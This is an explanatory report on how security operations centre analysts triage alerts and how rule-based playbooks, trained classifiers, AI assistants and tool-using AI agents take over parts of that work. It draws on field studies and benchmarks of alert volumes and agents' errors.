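# Security operations analysts and AI: how the work is changing and what is known about the risks

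## What is a security operations centre, and why does it have more alerts than it can investigate?

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to those it finds. Detection software sends the team alerts, which are notices that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. Analysts then either dismiss each alert as harmless, which closes it, or escalate it for deeper investigation. This sorting, called triage, has long been the usual entry-level job, and AI systems built on language models now do part of it.

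Because of the way detection rules work, SOCs commonly receive far more alerts than their analysts can investigate, and very few of those alerts come from successful attacks.

### From an event to an alert

Suppose someone at an office computer uses certutil, a Windows program for managing security certificates, to rewrite a file as ordinary text characters. An administrator might do this to email a certificate, while an intruder might do it to disguise a stolen document before copying it out of the company. In both cases the computer logs the same facts: the program, the time, the account and the full command. Records like this one, from computers, accounts and networks, make up an organisation's telemetry.

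Two kinds of software search telemetry for signs of attack. Endpoint detection software runs on each laptop or server (an "endpoint") and monitors the programs there. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs and alerts from the whole organisation, runs its own rules over them and lets analysts search everything in one place. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) asked security staff what triggers a response from their team. Endpoint alerts were the most common answer, at 86%, followed by automated SIEM alerts at 78% and reports from users at 77%.

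A detection rule is a standing query that the software runs against every new record. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) prints one for the certutil case, written in a widely used format called Sigma. The software raises a medium-severity alert if the command contains "-encode" and either the program's file name is certutil.exe or its built-in original name is CertUtil.exe. Checking the original name catches renamed copies. The rule's file lists legitimate use as a cause of some false alarms. These are hard to prevent because the rule works on one record at a time, and the record does not show why the person ran the command.

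The alert joins a queue, where an analyst picks it up and looks for the missing context, such as whether the account belongs to an administrator or whether the file left the network afterwards. The SOC keeps playbooks for common kinds of alert. Each playbook is a fixed, pre-approved sequence of steps. Analysts work through many playbooks by hand, but software can run some of them unaided, for instance by blocking the address an attack comes from.

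### Why rules are broad and most alerts harmless

A rule that matches only one version of an attack will miss the next, so rule writers target features that many versions share. Legitimate software often has those features too. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. One interviewee explained that malware changes so quickly that its signatures, the patterns that rules match, end up "very loose and very broad". Another described a customer who sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. Those two words are also a database command that attackers use, so the SOC could not switch off the rule that matched them, even though every sale set off an alarm.

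*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and two colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off at a commercial SOC that monitors networks for other organisations. Rules that matched a generalised characteristic created significantly more unnecessary work for analysts. One example in the paper is a rule that looks for outgoing web requests with the label "Go-http-client". Some malware sends this label because its makers never changed the default setting of the Go programming language. Many harmless programs send it for the same reason, and a single one can raise an alert with every request it makes.

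A benign trigger is an alert whose rule matched correctly although the activity was legitimate. Analysts distinguish these alerts from faults in the software. One analyst whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that 99% of alarms were false positives, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers. Only someone who knew the organisation could tell that the activity was legitimate.

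The most detailed count comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues worked with the centre's SOC to sort 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. At least 49% were benign triggers. Many of these came from security firms that the centre had engaged to probe its defences, and others came from old systems whose weak encryption the SOC had decided to tolerate. Another 27% were failed attack attempts. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01%, or 1,114 alerts. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include missed attacks. The count covers one unusually open network and leaves out endpoint alerts, so the shares may differ at an ordinary company.

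SOCs try to reduce the number of alerts their rules raise, usually by adding exclusions. An exclusion is a clause that stops a rule from raising an alert in one named circumstance, such as a backup program doing its nightly work. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced exclusions through nine years of changes to the main public collection of Sigma rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force three years after being added. Each exclusion also leaves a gap in detection. An attacker without special privileges could meet the conditions of 64% of the exclusions that name a file or its location just by choosing a suitable file name.

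Deleting old rules also carries a risk of missing incidents. At the SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied, 10 of 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

### The four outcomes of triage

Triage can go right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Escalating a real attack is a true positive and dismissing harmless activity is a true negative. A false positive is harmless activity that the person or AI doing the triage judged to be an attack. A false negative is a real attack judged harmless. (SOC staff also say "false positive" loosely, for any alert that turns out to be harmless, whatever the analyst decided about it.)

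The table uses invented numbers for a queue of 10,000 alerts.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless activity | 182 (false positives) | 9,798 (true negatives) | 9,980 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that triage catches (here 18 of 20, or 90%). Precision is the share of escalated alerts that come from real attacks (18 of 200, or 9%). The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks (20 in 10,000, or 0.2%).

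Precision is low even though this imaginary analyst wrongly escalated fewer than 2% of the harmless alerts, because there are so many harmless alerts that even this small share outnumbers the attacks. If the base rate were ten times higher and the analyst's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 50%. In their research review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit the computer scientist Axelsson with the formal version of this argument. They consider the effect a main cause of alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many false alarms. The argument applies to software as much as to people. The low base rate also makes accuracy a poor measure. The analyst in the table is right about 98.2% of the alerts, but someone who dismissed the entire queue unread would be right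 about 99.8%.

The two errors have very different consequences. When an analyst wrongly escalates an alert, a more senior analyst spends some time on it, finds the innocent explanation and closes it. But as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a wrongly dismissed alert may get no further review, and the attack then continues undetected.

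Escalating every alert is also risky, because too many escalations wear out the people who receive them. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A detection tool had found their malware, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff there may have doubted the alarm because false ones were so common.

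Recall is also hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, it covers only attacks that raised an alert, and network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues traced between 2018 and 2022. Second, the number of alerts per attack varies widely. Of the 1,114 attack alerts they counted, 1,101 came from a single break-in through a misconfigured database in November 2021. An analyst who escalated only a few of those would have caught the intruder. When an insider used the centre's machines to mine cryptocurrency, only one of that day's 24,921 alerts was relevant.

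### Who works in a SOC

SOCs usually divide analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 sorts incoming alerts. Tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, piecing together what happened across several machines and accounts. Tier 3 does expert work such as forensics and threat hunting (searching telemetry for attackers that no rule has caught). Detection engineers write and adjust the rules, though in many teams analysts do this too. Managers handle staffing, procedures and, in SOCs that serve paying customers, those customers' expectations.

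An in-house SOC belongs to the organisation it protects. A hired one, also called a managed SOC, usually watches several organisations at once. The difference affects triage because recognising a benign trigger takes local knowledge. In-house analysts can ask colleagues in the organisation, while analysts at a hired SOC see only the data the customer agrees to share and depend more on written playbooks. They often have no authority to shut anything down. Some of those Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also described pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine.

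Many organisations use both in-house staff and outside firms. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), 260 respondents said their organisations did triage in-house, 55 said they outsourced it and 128 said they did both. Organisations commonly hire an outside firm to cover nights and weekends, or to do first-line triage and escalate to in-house staff.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, publishes an annual survey of security operations centres (SOCs) with an industry sponsor. The sponsor was Elastic, which sells a SIEM, in 2025 and the security company Horizon3.ai in 2026. In the 2025 survey, 79% of SOCs operated around the clock. The most common team size was 2 to 10 people, and respondents most often said that a SOC needs 10 full-time staff. The most common length of service was three to five years, at 31%, and only 4% stayed for ten years or more. The 2026 survey,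 which had 444 respondents, has no new figures on these points, but lack of skilled staff was again the problem respondents named most often. The team size figure is the least certain. The most common size in the 2023 survey was 11 to 25 people, but the surveys reached different groups of respondents, so teams may not have shrunk.

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A team of ten that works around the clock can therefore keep about two people on duty at a time, and those two also have investigations to run.

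### More alerts than hours

The SOC at the Illinois centre had nine members. During the period for which Yang and colleagues sorted alerts by cause, its network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Software automatically blocked the source of some 45% of them, which left 13,764 a day for people. Teuwen and Zambon counted roughly 30 million alerts and 42 incidents at two customers of their commercial SOC in 390 days, or about 77,000 alerts a day. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week at one company, all from six rules in a single detection tool.

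Claims about the typical company usually have weaker support than these counts, none of which comes from a vendor's survey. Ndichu and colleagues describe high daily volumes and growing backlogs across the industry, but they rely on industry reports, a category that includes surveys by firms with products to sell. Their figure of tens to hundreds of billions of logged events a day at large companies comes from practitioners' reports.

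In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a high-severity alert. At ten minutes each, nine people who did nothing else for eight hours would get through 432 alerts, about 3% of the daily queue of 13,764 in Illinois. Most alerts are simpler, and analysts can close repeated ones in batches. But even at one minute per alert, each day's queue would fill almost 29 eight-hour shifts.

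So a SOC has to choose which alerts to read, and it can do some of the choosing without AI. Uetz and colleagues tested simple scoring formulas that rank an alert higher when, for example, its type is rare or several different rules have matched on the same machine within a short time. Analysts then read from the top of the list until their time runs out. Across eight sets of alerts, the formulas ranked a real attack alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by the severity label that comes with each rule. Four of the five networks that produced the alerts were test installations.

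## What does an entry-level analyst do during a shift?

A tier 1 analyst takes an alert from the queue, collects information about it from several systems, decides whether it looks like an attack and writes down the reasons. Collecting the information fills much of the shift, and the decision is usually quick.

The most detailed recent account is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students trained as tier 1 analysts there and worked regular shifts, taking notes on what they and their colleagues did. The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, each working 10 to 20 hours a week, plus two full-time analysts and two managers. The researchers, most of them at the University of South Florida, were looking for work that an AI tool could take over, so they may have focused more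 on repetitive tasks.

### The tasks of a tier 1 analyst

Analysts work through tickets, each of which records an alert and everything the team does about it. An analyst who opens a ticket reads what the detection software found and gathers context, such as what else the computer did at the time and whether the same alert has come up before. If the alert gives only a network address, the analyst finds out which device was using it and who owns the device. The analyst also looks up outside addresses, website names and suspicious files in databases of known threats.

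Next the analyst judges whether the activity was harmless and writes a report in the ticket, with the evidence attached. The analyst closes harmless alerts and sends suspicious ones to tier 2 or, at a hired SOC, to the customer. At the end of the shift, the next analysts take over any open tickets, so the notes must be clear enough for them to continue the work.

At the university, each system had its own login, search language and display format, and the systems didn't share information. Banstola and colleagues call the analyst "the integration layer". Analysts spent much of a shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting for the answer, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether the alert was a real intrusion.

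Analysts estimated how long a ticket took by hand. One said 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Another said 10 to 20 minutes, depending on how familiar the alert was, and a third said about 15 minutes, or up to an hour for something new. Nobody timed the manual work, so these figures are rough.

### One alert worked by hand

The alert in this table is invented, but steps 2 to 5 use the same four kinds of system as analysts at the university.

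| Step | What the analyst finds | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the alert | At 14:01 a computer on the network contacted 203.0.113.45, an outside address that a rule links to password-stealing malware | Lookup |
| 2. Check the outside address with reputation services | Two services list it as malicious and the others have no record of it | Lookup |
| 3. Search the SIEM for traffic to that address | One internal address, 10.20.4.17, contacted it every minute for nine minutes | Lookup |
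| 4. Find the device that had the internal address at 14:01 | A Windows laptop | Lookup |
| 5. Find the laptop's registered user | An employee in the payroll office | Lookup |
| 6. Consider whether this is normal for that user | Payroll staff have no reason to handle malware, and no security test is under way | Local knowledge |
| 7. Search the laptop's own records | A program that the user downloaded at 13:58 made the connections | Lookup |
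| 8. Decide | The laptop is probably infected, so the analyst escalates the alert | Judgement |
| 9. Write the ticket | The report gives the verdict and evidence, and recommends cutting the laptop off the network | Copying, and some judgement |

A newcomer with a good playbook could do the six lookups. Several must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Steps 4 and 5 are separate because networks usually assign internal addresses to devices temporarily. A different laptop might have 10.20.4.17 by evening, so the analyst needs the record for 14:01, and getting the time wrong could lead to the wrong person. The record identifies the laptop by its network card's hardware number, and a separate register links that number to a user.

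The reputation check in step 2 is quick, but the result can be hard to interpret. Attackers change addresses often, so a listed address may now belong to an innocent user, and an attacker may have only just started using an unlisted one. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that much network detection was unreliable for this reason. At the university, five tickets depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a rule had matched its traffic as malicious. Banstola and colleagues thought these tickets could have been decided either way. In four of the five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts closed the tickets as benign.

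One fact can change the verdict. If the laptop in the example belonged to someone who tests malware for the security team, the same nine minutes of traffic would probably be harmless. In one real case at the university, a Windows computer triggered a rule by contacting a public website that tells visitors their own internet address. Password-stealing malware uses such sites to report where a victim is. The analyst closed the ticket as benign because the site was harmless and nothing tied the computer to malware.

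Analysts also take the steps in different orders. Some at the university looked up every outside address before opening the internal logs. Others identified the device first and skipped the remaining lookups if the traffic had an innocent explanation, such as a routine update service. Their reports varied in length and layout, but all included screenshots of the lookups, which let readers confirm where the evidence came from.

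### The official task list

The NICE Framework is the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity work, which employers and colleges use to write job descriptions and plan courses. NIST, the US standards agency, released the current version, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, on 28 April 2026. The update added a role in supply chain security but did not change the tasks of SOC analysts.

Tier 1 work falls mainly under the Defensive Cybersecurity role. The University of the Philippines' *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, compiled from NIST's spreadsheet, lists 43 tasks, 124 knowledge items and 38 skills for this role. The table compares tier 1 work with the closest tasks on that list.

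| Tier 1 work | Nearest task in the NICE role |
|---|---|
| Taking an alert | Perform continuous monitoring of system activity |
| Gathering context | Analyze network traffic anomalies |
| Identifying the device and its user | Identify network device applications and operating systems (no task covers the user) |
| Looking up outside addresses and files | No specific task |
| Judging | Validate network alerts; determine causes of network alerts |
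| Writing the ticket | Document cybersecurity incidents |
| Escalating | Notify managers and incident responders of suspected incidents |
| Handing over to the next shift | No specific task; the nearest is a daily report on network events |

About a third of the 43 tasks resemble tier 1 work. More senior staff usually do much of the rest, such as writing detection rules, reconstructing attacks and advising on disaster recovery. The framework does not divide the role into tiers, and it assigns "incident triage" to a related role, Incident Response. A Canadian profile, TECHNATION's *Cybersecurity Operations Analyst* (2020), also combines a tier 1 analyst, a tier 2 malware specialist and a tier 3 threat hunter in a single role.

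Counting the official tasks is a poor way to estimate how analysts spend their time. Validating a network alert is one of the 43 tasks, but it takes up the first eight steps of the worked example. The list barely includes the copying and searching that fill much of a tier 1 shift, and AI does not appear in any of its tasks.

### Local and unwritten knowledge

Local knowledge, which settles step 6 in the example, often exists only in analysts' memories. Banstola and colleagues reprint a real alert about a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, a free service that makes a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers sometimes control malware through these tunnels. The alert named one group that had done so and included a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic was legitimate. Such an alert might deserve a long investigation at a bank, but tunnels are ordinary at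 the university, where students run their own devices. Analysts there closed at least 15 of these alerts as benign between late April and the end of July 2026. They knew how common the tunnels were, but the SOC had no tool for looking this up.

The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed gave similar examples from companies and government bodies. One analyst investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another firm, then found out that the customer had recently bought that firm. Another team was puzzled when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, which turned out not to be a working day there. In a third case, a SOC noticed a surge in an unusual kind of network traffic, and the networking team at the next desks could not explain it. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling either team.

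Before the interviews, the same researchers surveyed 20 SOC staff online. Eleven said they relied on experience and unwritten knowledge more than half the time. Eighteen agreed that a person must take part in detecting possible attacks and in the initial analysis. The survey was too small for statistical conclusions, and it predates the current AI tools. Only two of the 20 used any security tool based on machine learning.

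Analysts may also find it hard to put their reasons into words. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of one SOC to decide whether real alarms from the SOC's own systems indicated true security problems, and to explain each decision. The employees were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. This fits the idea that experienced people recognise familiar patterns without reasoning through each step. But with only two possible answers, some of the correct decisions may have been guesses.

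If an analyst makes the right decision but explains it wrongly or not at all, the next analyst cannot check it and a playbook writer cannot turn it into instructions. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 257 research documents and found that few covered whether analysts can justify their decisions.

### False alarms, burnout and turnover

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The interviews with 21 staff suggest that validating alarms is tiring because commercial tools often describe each rule in one sentence and keep its logic secret, so the analyst has to work out why the alarm went off. One interviewee had little respect for alarms that came without a reason. The researchers call the resulting strain "alarm burnout" and warn that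 it can make people stop reacting to alarms.

Management can add to the strain. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of three SOCs in educational institutions, in which Sundaramurthy and others traced burnout to problems that included how managers assessed analysts. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, so an analyst scores better by dismissing alerts quickly than by spending an hour on a puzzling one. This also made research harder, because analysts who gave interviews had less time to close tickets.

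*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations. According to its review, most studies link burnout to workload, poor support from management and the volume of false alarms. However, the SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not see false alarms as a primary issue. That study found disagreements between managers and analysts that could make a SOC less effective. Managers concentrated on performance figures, while analysts cared more about whether their tools were usable.

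Part of this disagreement may come from the definition of a false alarm. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms may say false alarms are rare and still spend most of the day dismissing harmless alerts. This is consistent with the survey results, in which respondents were almost evenly split on whether intrusion detection systems were inadequate, though most found the number of alerts overwhelming.

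These studies used small, non-random samples. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through their institutions' contacts, and five of the seven SOCs they studied were outside services hired by other organizations. The studies are therefore better evidence of what causes strain than of how many analysts burn out.

Evidence on turnover is weaker still. Banstola and colleagues say that monotonous triage contributes to people leaving, but they rely on earlier research for this rather than measuring it. The SANS figure for length of service, most often three to five years, does not distinguish people who leave exhausted from those who leave for a better job, a normal step after an entry-level post.

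### Repetition as training

Analysts have also learned from the repetition that tires them. Most of the university's analysts were students who stayed for one to two years, and the SOC was a place to learn as well as a working security team. By handling many similar tickets, a new analyst learns where to find each kind of evidence and what ordinary activity looks like on that network. This familiarity seems to save time. One analyst estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes and that a new kind could take an hour, though new kinds may also be harder in themselves.

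Written instructions cannot easily replace asking a colleague. Thurner and colleagues cite research by Stevens and others that found many incident response playbooks lacked clarity and detail, especially for less experienced analysts. New analysts fill the gaps by asking questions. The head of security at one in-house SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that an analyst who was unsure about an alarm could turn round and ask the manager, who sat three feet away.

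Neither Banstola nor Alahmadi and their colleagues measured how fast analysts learn. The closest thing to a benchmark comes from the university, where the researchers offered analysts an AI tool that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Managers limited the tool to experienced staff, who were less likely to miss its mistakes. Everyone they chose had worked there for at least six months.

Analysts probably learn more about false alarms than about missed attacks from routine tickets. When an analyst escalates a harmless alert, a senior colleague or a customer can explain why it was harmless. One hired SOC regularly reviews old tickets with its customers to find out which ones the customers did not need. But an analyst who dismisses a real attack may never hear about it. After correctly closing 15 tunnel alerts, an analyst has good reason to close the next one, even though the alert could look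 exactly the same if an intruder had set up the tunnel.

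## How does an AI system triage an alert?

SOCs use four kinds of automation for triage. A fixed playbook runs steps that a person wrote in advance. A trained classifier scores or groups alerts by comparing them with past ones. An AI assistant answers an analyst's questions, and an AI agent chooses and runs its own searches. The table lists them from least to most autonomous.

| Kind | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
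|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbook | An alert of a known kind | Written steps with conditions | Extra facts in the ticket, or an action such as a block | Meets a case that its writer did not foresee |
| Trained classifier | Features of the alert and the history of similar ones | A formula fitted to past alerts | A score or a group | Misjudges new activity and repeats old mistakes |
| AI assistant | A question and any text the analyst pastes in | A language model generates a reply | An explanation, a search query or a draft | Gives a fluent answer with wrong or missing facts |
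| AI agent | An alert, instructions and a set of tools | A language model picks a search, reads the result and picks the next | A verdict and a report | Stops too early, or trusts the alert too much |

### Fixed playbooks

Software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). For an alert about a malware address, a playbook might look up the address in two reputation services, copy the results into the ticket and block the address if both services list it. A playbook always treats identical alerts the same way, so a SOC can test and approve it before use. But its writer has to foresee every case. If an attacker uses an address that nobody has listed yet, the playbook finds nothing and goes on to its next step.

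A demonstration in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared fixed rules with a language model on six invented alerts, four of which were attacks. The rules caught three of the attacks and the model caught all four, but six alerts are far too few to rank the two methods.

Fixed steps still suit predictable lookups. Elastic says its own security team triages alerts with software the company also sells. One main workflow runs 12 smaller ones, which look things up, call three AI agents and post the results. The company advises using an agent only for work that takes reading and reasoning, such as finding patterns in old case notes, because a fixed search is faster and cheaper.

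### Trained classifiers

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a classifier that the security company Sophos runs in its managed SOC. AACT uses few details of the alert itself. Most of its input is a record of what analysts recently did with similar alerts, expressed as rates such as this one:

investigation rate = similar alerts that analysts investigated ÷ similar alerts that analysts have dealt with

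Two alerts count as similar if they belong to the same category or if they involve the same account, computer or other item at the same customer. AACT calculates the rates over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. For categories, it calculates them both for the individual customer and across all customers.

Suppose analysts handled 200 alerts about unfamiliar sign-ins at one customer in the past 30 days and investigated 6 of them. The 30-day investigation rate is 3%, so a new alert of this kind would normally get a low score. But if analysts investigated 4 of yesterday's 5 alerts about one account, that account's one-day rate is 80%, which would raise the score of any new alert that names it.

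AACT combines these rates with a few other facts, such as how long ago the customer last had an alert of this category. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an analyst is to investigate the alert. The software closes alerts that score below a chosen threshold and ranks the rest for analysts.

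Because AACT predicts what analysts would do, it also learns their mistakes. If they routinely dismiss a kind of alert that occasionally comes from an attack, AACT will give those alerts low scores. A new category has no history from which to calculate a rate, so AACT sets the rate to zero, the same as for a category that analysts always dismiss. Other inputs, such as the number of recent alerts in the category, may help the model distinguish the two cases. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a starting estimate would be more principled than zero.

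Other classifiers analyze the sequence of events. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that several harmless-looking events can add up to an attack. A link to a newly registered website may belong to a start-up company, and a program may be compressed to protect its maker's code. If both appear on one computer, followed by regular contact with an unknown server, an infection is more likely.

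DeepCASE takes a security event and up to ten events that preceded it on the same machine within a day. A neural network predicts the event from the earlier ones, and its internal weights indicate which of them were relevant. The software then groups sequences in which similar events were relevant. An analyst inspects a few sequences from each group and labels the whole group. The software gives the same label to later sequences that match the group.

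DeepCASE leaves some sequences unlabelled, for instance when the network cannot predict the event or no known group is close enough, and these go to a person. Turcotte and colleagues tested DeepCASE on alerts from simulated networks. On average, it left 8,558 of 127,152 alerts unlabelled, including 6,389 attack alerts. It caught 93% of the attack alerts among those it labelled, but only 67% of all attack alerts if the unlabelled ones count as missed.

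The method also assumes that similar sequences deserve the same label, as *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance on Explainable Network Security Alert Classifications* (2025) points out. It could therefore put an attacker's activity in a harmless group if that activity resembles routine work. Analysts can look at the network's weights to see why a sequence was put in a particular group, but nobody had evaluated whether these explanations were correct until that study.

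A classifier with too little information can do worse than no classifier. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on about 1.6 million alerts, in which a trained model ranked groups of alerts using only the name of the rule and a rough count. Analysts who reviewed the first quarter of the ranked queue would have seen 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. They would have seen 42.4% if the queue had been sorted by count alone, and about 25% if it had been in random order.

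Classifiers also need a long, well-kept record of past decisions, and according to *CORTEX* (2025) they can be unreliable when activity follows a new pattern. Field evidence is limited. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening, including work on language models, and only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs.

### AI assistants

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it is given. An AI assistant usually lets people use one through a chat window. An analyst who gets the certutil alert can paste in the command, and the assistant can explain what "-encode" does and why both administrators and intruders use it. It can also write a SIEM search or tidy up a report. But it works only from the conversation, so it cannot determine why this person ran the command unless the analyst supplies the evidence.

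Analysts seem to use assistants mostly for this kind of help. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others that looked at 3,090 questions 45 SOC analysts asked over ten months. The analysts mainly wanted technical records explained or reports reworded, and they made the decisions themselves.

The usual failure is an answer that reads well but is wrong or incomplete. Banstola and colleagues also cite Kramer and others, who studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts and found that those a model wrote on its own often left out critical details or contained factual errors.

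### How an agent works

An AI agent uses the same kind of model but connects it to tools, which are small programs that run a search and return the result. The model still only generates text, and ordinary software around it carries out the searches. The university's agent, which Banstola and colleagues built during their fieldwork, follows a common pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting:

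1. The software sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), the alert and a list of tools with the input each one accepts.
2. The model writes a short passage about what it still needs to know, then names a tool and the values to search for.
3. The software checks that the request is valid and runs the search.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.
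5. The model either requests another search, which repeats steps 2 to 4, or writes the final report.

A playbook can also use the result of one search in the next, but its writer has to plan the order, while an agent can choose a different next step when a result is unexpected. For example, if the first search shows that the firewall blocked the traffic, the agent may look for other contact with the same address before it tries to find the laptop's owner.

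An agent's tools determine what it can find out. The university's agent could retrieve tickets, search logs, look up devices and their owners, query reputation services and the web, decode data and look up detection rules. Tsegai and colleagues gave the agents in their benchmark four search tools and a list of machines. One tool found related alerts, and another followed an address or username through the security records. The other two counted alerts and looked for spikes or rare combinations.

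The check in step 3 catches some of the model's errors. On two tickets at the university, the model gave a numerical address to a tool that only takes website names, and called another tool by a name that did not exist. Both requests failed visibly and did no harm.

### A malware-address alert in the loop

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) shows how an earlier version of the university's agent handled a real alert. On 19 November 2025, a rule matched encrypted traffic from the university to an outside address that the rule linked to malware. The table compares the agent's steps with the steps an analyst took by hand for the invented alert in the previous section.

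| Agent's step | Result | Manual step it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the Splunk log system for traffic between the two addresses in the alert | Connections at about the time of the alert | 3. Search for traffic |
| 2. Look up the website name and address on VirusTotal, which collects ratings from many security products | 17 of 95 products flagged the name, and none flagged the address | 2. Check reputation |
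| 3. Search Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM, for the internal address behind the connection | One internal address | 3. Search for traffic |
| 4. Search the records of which device had that address at the time | The device's name and hardware number | 4. Find the device |
| 5. Look up the device in the organisation's directory | A Windows computer and its owner | 5. Find the user |
| 6. Write the report | "Likely compromised", with advice to isolate the computer and block the website | 8 and 9. Decide and write the ticket (as a draft) |

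The agent did the searching and copying across five systems and avoided two easy mistakes. Checking only the IP address would have turned up a clean record, because only the domain name had a bad reputation. The device records used US Eastern time, five hours behind the time in the alert, so searching them without converting the time could have identified the wrong computer.

The agent skipped two of the manual steps. It did not consider whether the owner had a reason to contact the site, such as testing malware for the security team (step 6), and it did not look for the program that made the connections (step 7). An analyst who receives this report has to do both steps or accept the verdict without them, and still has to read the report, make the decision and file the ticket.

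How much copying the agent saves depends on which systems it can reach. The same paper includes a system prompt for a setup with less access, where the model has to write the search for the internal address, then wait for a person to run it and paste in the result. Even with the later version of the agent, analysts filled in details about the device, user or traffic by hand on 12 of 108 tickets because its tools had found nothing.

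A second ticket shows how an agent can trust an alert too much. A rule had flagged a web request as a possible attempt to slip commands into a database using the REVERSE function. The agent treated the rule's match and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, called the request malicious and recommended isolating the server. The traffic data had been available from the start, but the agent checked it only after the analyst told it to. The request was for an ordinary image whose file name happened to contain "Reverse(1)", and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

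### How an agent decides to stop

The loop ends when the model writes a report instead of requesting another search, so the model determines whether there is enough evidence. The surrounding software can add limits. Tsegai and colleagues allowed their ReAct agent five tool calls per alert, and it averaged fewer. The university's software ends any run that exceeds a time limit and marks it as failed, so an incomplete investigation doesn't produce a verdict.

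Agents often stop too soon after a search that finds nothing. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, the ReAct agent wrongly dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did. A search can miss a real attack because it covered the wrong hour, used the wrong name for a machine, or looked for activity the system hadn't logged.

The agent also investigated less before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, averaging 0.92 successful searches versus 1.24, although a wrong dismissal is usually the more serious error. In response, Tsegai and colleagues proposed a design called AIDA, which requires stronger evidence for dismissal than for escalation. Their comparison used one simulated network and one model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Newer models may be less prone to the problem.

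### What the report contains

An agent's report usually contains a verdict, the reasons for it, the evidence and a recommendation. The university's agent used the SOC's report format, so analysts could attach its draft to the ticket.

Elastic publishes the template that its investigating agent fills in. The first line gives the verdict, a confidence figure between 0 and 100% and a reason of up to 50 words. The agent must then state which technical condition triggered the rule, what a malicious case would look like and whether this alert matches it. It also lists every search it ran, and it must state when it found no related alerts within five minutes before or after the alert. This statement helps a reader tell an empty search from one the agent never ran.

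The model writes its confidence figure in the same way as the rest of the report, so a figure of 90% can't be assumed to mean that nine in ten such verdicts are right unless someone has compared past figures with the outcomes. Elastic stores the agent's verdict and confidence next to the analyst's reason for closing the case, which makes this comparison possible.

### Access to systems and data

An agent with read-only access can search but cannot change anything. At the university, the model could use only a fixed set of read-only tools, so the worst result of a bad run was a wasted investigation. An agent with write access can also close tickets or contain suspected threats, so a wrong verdict could cut an innocent employee off from the network. Some systems allow limited writing, such as Elastic's workflow, which posts the agents' summary to the case and the team's chat channel.

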